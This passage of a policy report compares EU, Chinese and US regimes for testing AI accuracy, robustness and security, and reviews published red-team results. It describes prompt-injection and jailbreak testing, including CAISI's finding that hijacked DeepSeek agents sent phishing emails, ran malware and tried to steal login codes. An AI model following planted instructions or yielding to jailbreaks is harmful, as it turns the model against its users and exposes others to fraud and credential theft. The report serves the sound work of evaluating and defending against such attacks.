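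Manufacturers who rely on cited standards are presumed compliant at first, but an authority with good evidence can overturn that presumption. The Commission put this more strongly in a reply to the European Ombudsman, writing that such manufacturers are "automatically deemed compliant".

The presumption also applies only to the requirements that a cited standard covers, and no cited standard yet covers Article 15. The only standard cited so far, EN 18286, is about quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October through Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology policy. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as part of a broader suite of standards, with requirements for organisations in any sector. A company that follows EN 18286 should have sound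 procedures for planning and repeating its tests, but it could still sell a hiring tool that ranks applicants badly.

Until the other standards are available, providers have to justify their own choices. If a provider hasn't applied harmonised standards, Annex IV of the AI Act requires it to describe in detail the solutions it used instead and list any other standards or specifications it applied. The hiring company could name its attacks using NIST's taxonomy, test for prompt injection with OWASP's procedure and organise its measures as in the enquiry draft of prEN 18282. None of this would create a presumption of conformity, but an authority would find it harder to dismiss published methods than ones the company had invented. The draft is the riskiest of the three to rely on because CEN may change it after the enquiry.

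### Common specifications as a fallback

If standards take too long, the Commission can write the technical rules itself, as common specifications. A provider that follows them gets the same presumption of conformity as under a harmonised standard. A provider that doesn't must show that its own solution is at least as good, which makes common specifications harder to depart from than harmonised standards.

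The AI Act allows the Commission to adopt common specifications only if two conditions are met. First, the standards bodies must have refused the Commission's request for a standard, missed its deadline or delivered something unsuitable. Second, there must be no prospect of citing a suitable standard within a reasonable time. The first condition is met for all three Article 15 topics because JTC 21 has missed its deadline. The second is easier to meet for accuracy and robustness, which have no public draft, than for cybersecurity, where the enquiry on the draft is over.

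Kommerskollegium's *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's trade agency, discusses plans to extend this fallback to more EU laws. It warns that adopting common specifications before the EU reforms its standardisation system could cause fragmentation and uncertainty. It also describes the copyright question as unresolved. Standards bodies sell their texts, but EU law is free to read, so the Commission probably couldn't copy JTC 21's unfinished drafts into a legal act.

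The Commission has since proposed a reform that would speed up standard-setting and give smaller companies more representation, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (October 2026). The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree, so the reform will probably come too late to help with Article 15.

### Filing a chatbot in China

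GB/T 45654-2025 is only a recommendation, but the duty to assess a chatbot comes from binding rules that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued with six other agencies in 2023. Providers whose services can shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a safety assessment and file with the authorities. A company that offers its own model must complete the full filing, while an app that calls another company's filed model usually needs only a simpler registration. The CAC counted 302 filed services and 105 registered ones at the end of 2024.

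The standard applies to providers and serves as a reference for regulators and third-party evaluators. Under the 2024 technical document that preceded it, a provider could do the assessment itself or hire an evaluator. If the provider did the assessment, at least three responsible people, including the company's legal representative, had to sign the report.

The regulator then does its own checks. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials from the CAC's local offices were putting batches of questions to models from companies including ByteDance and Alibaba, and reviewing their training data and safety procedures. An employee of one AI company said the company had failed the first time for reasons that weren't very clear, and that the process took months. Practice may have changed since then, as this account predates GB/T 45654-2025. But the standard is only a reference for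 regulators, and China has no equivalent of the European presumption of conformity, so a provider that scores 93% in its own test still can't be sure of approval.

A provider that fails can't lawfully open its chatbot to the public. After launch, authorities can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. In June 2025 the CAC announced that the first phase of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products. That is evidence of active enforcement, but it doesn't show whether anyone checks the standard's more detailed measures.

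CSET's translators doubt how far authorities can enforce the stricter requirements. Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly, and the final standard added detailed procedures for keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data unless the developer has permission. The translators cite no cases to support their judgement. It seems more plausible for training data than for a chatbot's answers, because an official can ask a chatbot 300 forbidden questions in an afternoon but has to rely on the company's records to learn where billions of sentences came from.

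### How NIST's guidance becomes binding

The simplest route is a contract. A US hospital that buys the X-ray classifier could require the supplier to test it against every evasion attack in NIST's taxonomy. If the supplier skipped the tests, the hospital could sue for breach of contract without involving NIST.

Federal purchasing could spread the guidance much further. Federal agencies must protect their information systems with controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy measures, and NIST is now preparing overlays that adapt those controls to AI. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* lists five planned uses: generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development. The overlays will draw on the attack taxonomy, so an agency that adopted one could pass parts of the taxonomy on to its suppliers. They concern security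 and would not set accuracy requirements.

For now, suppliers have little guidance to follow. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025. In January 2026 it circulated an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay and was still asking for views on the structure and level of detail (NIST, 2026). The project page, updated on 20 October, lists no later text. Meanwhile, Congress directed the Pentagon in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 to develop a security framework for AI and apply it to contractors.

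Sector regulators have their own powers. The X-ray classifier would normally need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration, which reviews evidence of its performance whether or not the developer has followed NIST guidance.

State laws can also reward companies for using the guidance. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bans certain harmful uses of AI. It gives a company a possible defence if it discovers its own violation through adversarial testing, or through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's voluntary risk management profile for generative AI.

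Federal policy in 2026 has kept testing voluntary. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. The order set up classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency and a period for government review before a model's release, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes a clause that rules out using the testing framework to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The benchmarks measure what the most advanced models can do, such as finding security holes, so they wouldn't show whether an X-ray classifier is accurate or a chatbot resists hidden instructions.

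NIST's new vocabulary comes from a second order, of 29 September, which told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). The definition could matter for contracts, because a narrow one might leave it unclear whether a simple classifier still counts as super intelligence. The White House announced an accord with industry on the same day as the order, and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

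### What a pass means in each place

| | EU | China | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the test | The provider, later guided by European standards | TC260 sets sample sizes and pass marks; the provider compiles the questions | The company, its customer or a sector regulator |
| Who runs it | The provider, with a notified body for some systems | The provider or a hired evaluator, followed by the regulator | Whoever the contract or regulator names |
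| Who sees the results | Authorities on request; customers see the declared accuracy | The regulator | Usually the company and its customer |
| What failure can lead to | Correction, withdrawal or a fine | No launch, or suspension | Lost sales, a contract claim or a regulator's refusal |

In the EU, the company that sells the hiring tool signs a claim that it passes. A false claim could lead to a fine, but an authority may not examine the evidence until someone complains. In China, a pass means that a regulator has accepted the service. Users can see a chatbot's filing number but not whether it scored 91% or 99%, so the number doesn't help them choose between two filed chatbots.

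European customers should be able to learn more. For most high-risk uses, including recruitment, the entry in the EU database includes the instructions for use, where the provider must declare the tool's accuracy. The full test reports are in the technical documentation, which authorities can request but customers can't.

The people who write a test can also make it easier or harder to pass. Commission officials attend JTC 21's meetings as counsellors but don't draft the standards, and the committee's confidentiality rules make it hard for outsiders to find out which experts argued for a weaker clause.

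The classified American benchmarks are even more secret than China's question banks, which has the advantage that developers can't train their models on the questions. But buyers can't judge whether the questions were good, and a pass is of little use to anyone who can't see the results.

### Reusing one body of test evidence

Suppose a company sells one language model as a public assistant in China, a hiring tool in Europe and an office assistant for a US federal agency. To test it, the company hides instructions in 1,000 documents, and the model follows the instructions in 10 of those documents. For every attempt, the company records the document, the output, the model version, the settings and what it assumed the attacker knew.

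The US agency could treat this record as a test of indirect prompt injection, labelled with NIST's identifiers. In the EU, it could support the cybersecurity part of the hiring tool's technical documentation, as long as the test documents resembled real CVs. Chinese assessors look for logs and a method of detecting malicious inputs, so the record could help there too, although the 1% success rate wouldn't count towards any pass mark.

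Other results are less useful across jurisdictions. China's qualified rate comes from questions about 31 content risks, so a European authority would learn almost nothing from it about how fairly the hiring tool ranks applicants. The 90% mark also applies to the model before filtering, whereas Article 15 applies to the whole tool, including its filters. The tool's accuracy figures would be useful to an American employer, but the Chinese output test doesn't use them. Privacy law may also limit what evidence the company can share, since real CVs are personal data that it can't freely send to an evaluator in another country.

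If the company fine-tunes the model for each product, a test result for the original may not hold for the other versions. Repeating part of the test on each version would at least reveal large changes. For example, if fine-tuning raised the attack success rate from 1% to 5%, 300 attempts would produce an average of 15 successes instead of three.

Even when the models are identical, no authority has to accept another's assessment. The AI Act lets foreign organisations act as notified bodies only if the EU has an agreement with their country. International certificates, such as those under ISO/IEC 42001, don't give a company a presumption of conformity either. American customers have the most freedom, and could accept the European documentation simply because they find it convincing.

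The three jurisdictions also differ on when a system must be reassessed. In the EU, a substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, unless the system keeps learning and the provider planned the change and documented it in the first assessment. In China, an important update requires the provider to repeat its own assessment. The American agency can set its own rule in the contract. A company that updates its model every month would therefore do best to automate the 1,000 hidden-instruction attempts and rerun them on all three products after each update, even when only one authority requires it.

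## What published test results show

No published study appears to have run a Chinese content test, a US hijacking test and a test based on Article 15 on the same model. The closest case is DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose models American and Chinese researchers have tested separately, using different methods.

### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek

In September 2025 CAISI, a centre at NIST, compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, some of them private (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded parameters (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*), so the tests did not cover any filters in the company's own service.

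Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were processing. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and leaked login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

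A ratio of 12 could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%, but press reports on the full evaluation give some of the underlying rates. R1 tried to steal two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, while the American models did so in 4%, according to Ticong. V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts, while the leading American model produced none, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

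NIST sets no pass mark, so these results are not a failure under any NIST text. They do measure an agent's actions, which China's output tests leave out, so an agent may download and run malware without writing any text that contains one of the 31 listed risks.

### A better result in 2026

CAISI's next published hijacking results were much better for a Chinese developer. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, from a Beijing company. The agent worked with invented emails, calendar entries and documents in which CAISI had hidden instructions. CAISI chose the most effective of 31 public attacks for each model, malicious task and type of document, then measured its success on separate test cases. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

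CAISI then used an automated system to search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. A test limited to the public attacks would have given GLM-5.2 a perfect score. However, the search covered only one malicious task and one type of document, so it is narrower evidence than the first test.

The choice of public attacks also affects test results. In a red-teaming competition that CAISI ran with the UK AI Security Institute and the company Gray Swan, attacks that beat robust models tended to work on weaker ones, but the reverse was less common. Attacks developed against weak models may therefore be a poor test of strong ones.

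GLM-5.2 did less well on misuse. It refused most of 30 malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective public jailbreak. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved developing a working exploit step by step, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. With only 30 hacking requests, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points for a model that complied with 10% of them.

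CAISI tested the American models with the filters used in their public versions, and the Chinese models without any added filters, as they would run for someone who downloaded them. This is realistic for a company choosing between the two, but it compares a finished product with a bare model. A European provider that built a hiring tool on GLM-5.2 would need new test results with its own filters in place, because Article 15 applies to the whole system.

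### When developers choose the benchmark

CAISI's other evaluations cover accuracy more fully. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming, hacking and abstract reasoning. It found the model level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old, while DeepSeek's own results put it roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

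Both sets of figures could be correct, because DeepSeek reported benchmarks on which its model did well, while CAISI included private ones that the model could not have seen in training. A provider declaring its system's accuracy under Article 15(3) can also choose the metric and test set, unless the European standard limits that choice.

Small details of the test also affect the score. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's results on three mathematics benchmarks were 5–10% lower without a prompt the developer recommended. An accuracy figure would be hard to reproduce if the provider didn't publish the prompt with it.

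### Tests built on the Chinese risk categories

The largest recent comparison of models under Chinese rules does not produce a simple ranking by country. Cui, Fang and colleagues (2026) put 2,303 questions to 20 models in *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations*. Most of the questions came from a test suite by Fudan University and the China Electronics Standardization Institute, and 203 were new questions about China's constitution. Three AI judges decided whether each answer complied with TC260-003, the 2024 predecessor of GB/T 45654-2025.

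Claude-4.5 scored 98.3%, the Chinese model Qwen3 98.0%, GPT-5.1 95.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 84.2% and Llama-3.1-70B 76.0%. Five of the 11 non-Chinese models met the compliance threshold. The gap between Chinese and other models was widest on the constitution and "socialist core values", and much narrower on commercial offences.

These scores come from plain questions. Three studies repeated their questions with jailbreaks or disguised wording, and the results were far worse:

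| Study | Models | Unacceptable answers, plain questions | Unacceptable answers, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | 13 models, average | 3.2% | 59.0% |
| Yang and colleagues, 2026 | Four Chinese models, range | 0.9–3.4% | 11.7–30.1% |
| Cui and colleagues, 2026 | Chinese models, average | 3.0% | 9.4% |
| Cui and colleagues, 2026 | Other models, average | 11.4% | 38.6% |

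*JailBench* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) bases its categories on TC260-003. It combines 540 questions with 20 jailbreak prompts chosen for their effectiveness, so its 59% average failure rate under attack describes a strong attacker. On the plain questions, the five Chinese models failed about a fifth as often as the other eight. Under attack, the Chinese models failed about 61% of the time on average, compared with about 58% for the others. InternLM2, one of the Chinese models, gave no harmful answers to the plain questions but gave harmful answers to 51% of the attacks.

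In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested four models using an internal company policy instead of TC260's list, so their test only resembles the official one. They wrote 538 plain questions and 8,877 altered versions. All four models would pass a 90% mark on the plain questions, but none would on the altered ones.

Cui and colleagues found that Chinese models resisted attacks better than the others. This seems to conflict with the result from Liu and colleagues, but Cui and colleagues tested newer models and used different attacks. The milder of their two attacks even raised the Chinese models' average score from 97.0% to 98.8%, perhaps because it triggered the models' safeguards.

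GB/T 45654-2025 doesn't require a provider to include such attacks in its question bank. On this evidence, whether the provider includes them can affect the result more than whether the pass mark is 90% or 95%.

### DeepSeek under both approaches

Ying, Zheng and colleagues wrote 3,100 test cases in Chinese and English, also based on TC260-003, for *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025). They did not score the category for sensitive services, such as medical information, because judging accuracy there takes expert knowledge. The table shows their results beside CAISI's. The plain-question figures are averages over the four remaining categories.

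| Test | R1 | V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese categories, plain questions in Chinese | 22% unsafe | 9% unsafe |
| Chinese categories, plain questions in English | 62% unsafe | 13% unsafe |
| Chinese categories, with jailbreaks | Typically 80–95% unsafe | 95–100% unsafe in many categories |
| CAISI, with a jailbreak | 94% answered (R1-0528) | No figure |
| CAISI, hijacking | 37% tried to steal login codes | 48% produced phishing emails (V3.1) |

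V3 would have narrowly cleared a 90% threshold on plain questions in Chinese, while its successor, V3.1, produced phishing emails in nearly half of CAISI's hijacking attempts. Because these are different versions, the results don't prove that one model passed one test and failed the other. A model could do both without contradiction, because the Chinese test concerns what a model writes when someone asks a question, while the hijacking test concerns whose instructions an agent follows.

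R1 would have failed both. It did worse than V3 on plain questions but generally better under jailbreaks, so a buyer who ranked the two on plain questions would have picked V3, which was generally easier to jailbreak.

Ying and colleagues report an average gap of 21.7 percentage points between English and Chinese results. The gap was about 40 points for R1 and less than 4 for V3. A provider whose chatbot serves both languages therefore can't assume that a good result in one carries over to the other. This supports TC260's rule that the question banks must cover every supported language.

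### When the same answer passes in one country and counts against a model in another

On political subjects, the American and Chinese tests can reward opposite behaviour. CAISI found that answers from Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched Communist Party talking points about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI counts this as censorship, but a Chinese assessor would probably regard many of the same answers as consistent with "socialist core values".

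A refusal is just as ambiguous, because a model that avoids a whole subject can look safe in a test of harmful content without being good at recognising harm. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tests whether models will help with influence campaigns, and includes 50 factually grounded claims that are critical of China. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of harmless requests but only 18% of requests involving the claims critical of China. Claude Opus 5 complied with 70% of the harmless requests and 83% of those involving the claims critical of China.

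### How much depends on the judge

In large tests, another AI model usually decides whether each answer is acceptable. Cui and colleagues checked their AI judges against three legal experts on 249 answers. A single judge found only 59% of the answers that the experts considered non-compliant. Three judges together found 95.5% after learning from experts' corrections. The percentages imply that only 22 of the 249 answers were non-compliant and that the three judges found 21 of them.

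China's software check could pass a chatbot that should fail if the software misses too many risky answers. If 16% of a chatbot's answers are risky and the software finds 59% of those without raising false alarms, the measured rate would be about 9.4%, and the chatbot would wrongly pass. The separate check by people exists partly to catch such errors, but people also disagree with each other. Agreement among the three experts was 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

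Attacks make it harder to judge whether an answer is unsafe. Yang and colleagues tested seven automated judges on the altered questions, and none was best at both finding unsafe answers and avoiding false alarms. In *TeleAI-Safety* (2025), a comparison of jailbreak tests, two classifiers scored the results of the same attack on the same older model, giving success rates of 95% and 16%. Readers can't compare attack success rates from two laboratories unless both name the judge they used.

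### Benchmarks based on the AI Act

European law has also inspired benchmarks, but none has official status. The best-known early one is COMPL-AI, from 2024. *VERA* (2026), which describes a newer dashboard for assessing language models under the Act, reports that COMPL-AI's developers derived 18 technical requirements from six broad principles and linked 12 of the requirements to public benchmarks. The other six requirements include explainability and corrigibility (roughly, whether people can correct the system), which have no agreed technical definition.

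A good COMPL-AI score is therefore evidence that a language model meets one team's interpretation of the EU AI Act. The benchmark doesn't test high-risk systems built for a particular purpose.

*Governance-as-Code* (2026) tries to turn Articles 8–15 into automatic checks and identifies seven places where generative AI doesn't fit them. One is the robustness of open-ended output. For a classifier that makes diagnoses from images, a program can count how many diagnoses change when the images are altered. If a spelling mistake in a request changes the wording of a chatbot's letter to a landlord, the program has to assess whether the new letter is worse.

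*AIReg-Bench* (2025) tests how well language models assess compliance with the EU AI Act, including its requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A model with a high score is good at judging whether other systems meet Article 15, but may not be robust itself.

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) points out that the AI Act, NIST's risk framework and China's rules for generative AI don't specify which benchmarks to use. Providers therefore have no official test to pass under them, and it matters more whether a benchmark measures what its users think it does.

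### Whether a rival government's tests can be trusted

CAISI's mandate gives critics a fair reason for suspicion. The US government's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate advanced Chinese models, and CAISI's tasks include assessing "adversary AI systems". When the DeepSeek results came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed that "American AI dominates". The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that Chinese models' security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. A Chinese developer could hardly refute that claim by doing well in ordinary evaluations.

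Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, calls CAISI's 2025 evaluation a "political hit piece". He objects that outsiders can't check its private benchmarks, that it left out open models such as Llama and Mistral, and that it tested for Chinese bias but not American bias. Hartford makes models without safety restrictions, so he has a stake in the argument. He doesn't dispute that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak than heavily safety-trained American ones, but attributes this to a smaller safety budget.

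The complaint about missing models is partly justified. CAISI included one open-weight American model, gpt-oss, but one is too few to separate the effect of a model being Chinese from the effect of its being open-weight.

Independent tests do support CAISI's findings on jailbreaks, though. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on R1, and all 50 worked. If those prompts were a random sample, the true success rate would be at least 94% with 95% confidence. Ying and colleagues, several of whom work at Beihang University and the Chinese security company 360, also found very high success rates. In their tests, another Chinese model, Hunyuan, gave unsafe answers to only 1.9% of the jailbreak prompts on average, so Chinese models did not all share this weakness.

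CAISI has also published results that favor Chinese models, which doesn't fit a campaign against Chinese AI. It found that no public attack hijacked GLM-5.2, and that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI says it committed to the V4 Pro benchmarks beforehand. That is a good answer to the charge that it picks benchmarks by their results, but the commitment applied to a test of capabilities, not to the 2025 hijacking figures.

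Those hijacking figures have the least outside support, because the Cisco and Beihang tests dealt with jailbreaks. Joint testing by several governments could help, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation of Moonshot AI's model by the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, covers the model's ability to perform hacking tasks, not its resistance to attack. A Chinese laboratory would settle more of the dispute by repeating the DeepSeek hijacking tests on the same versions with the same filters.
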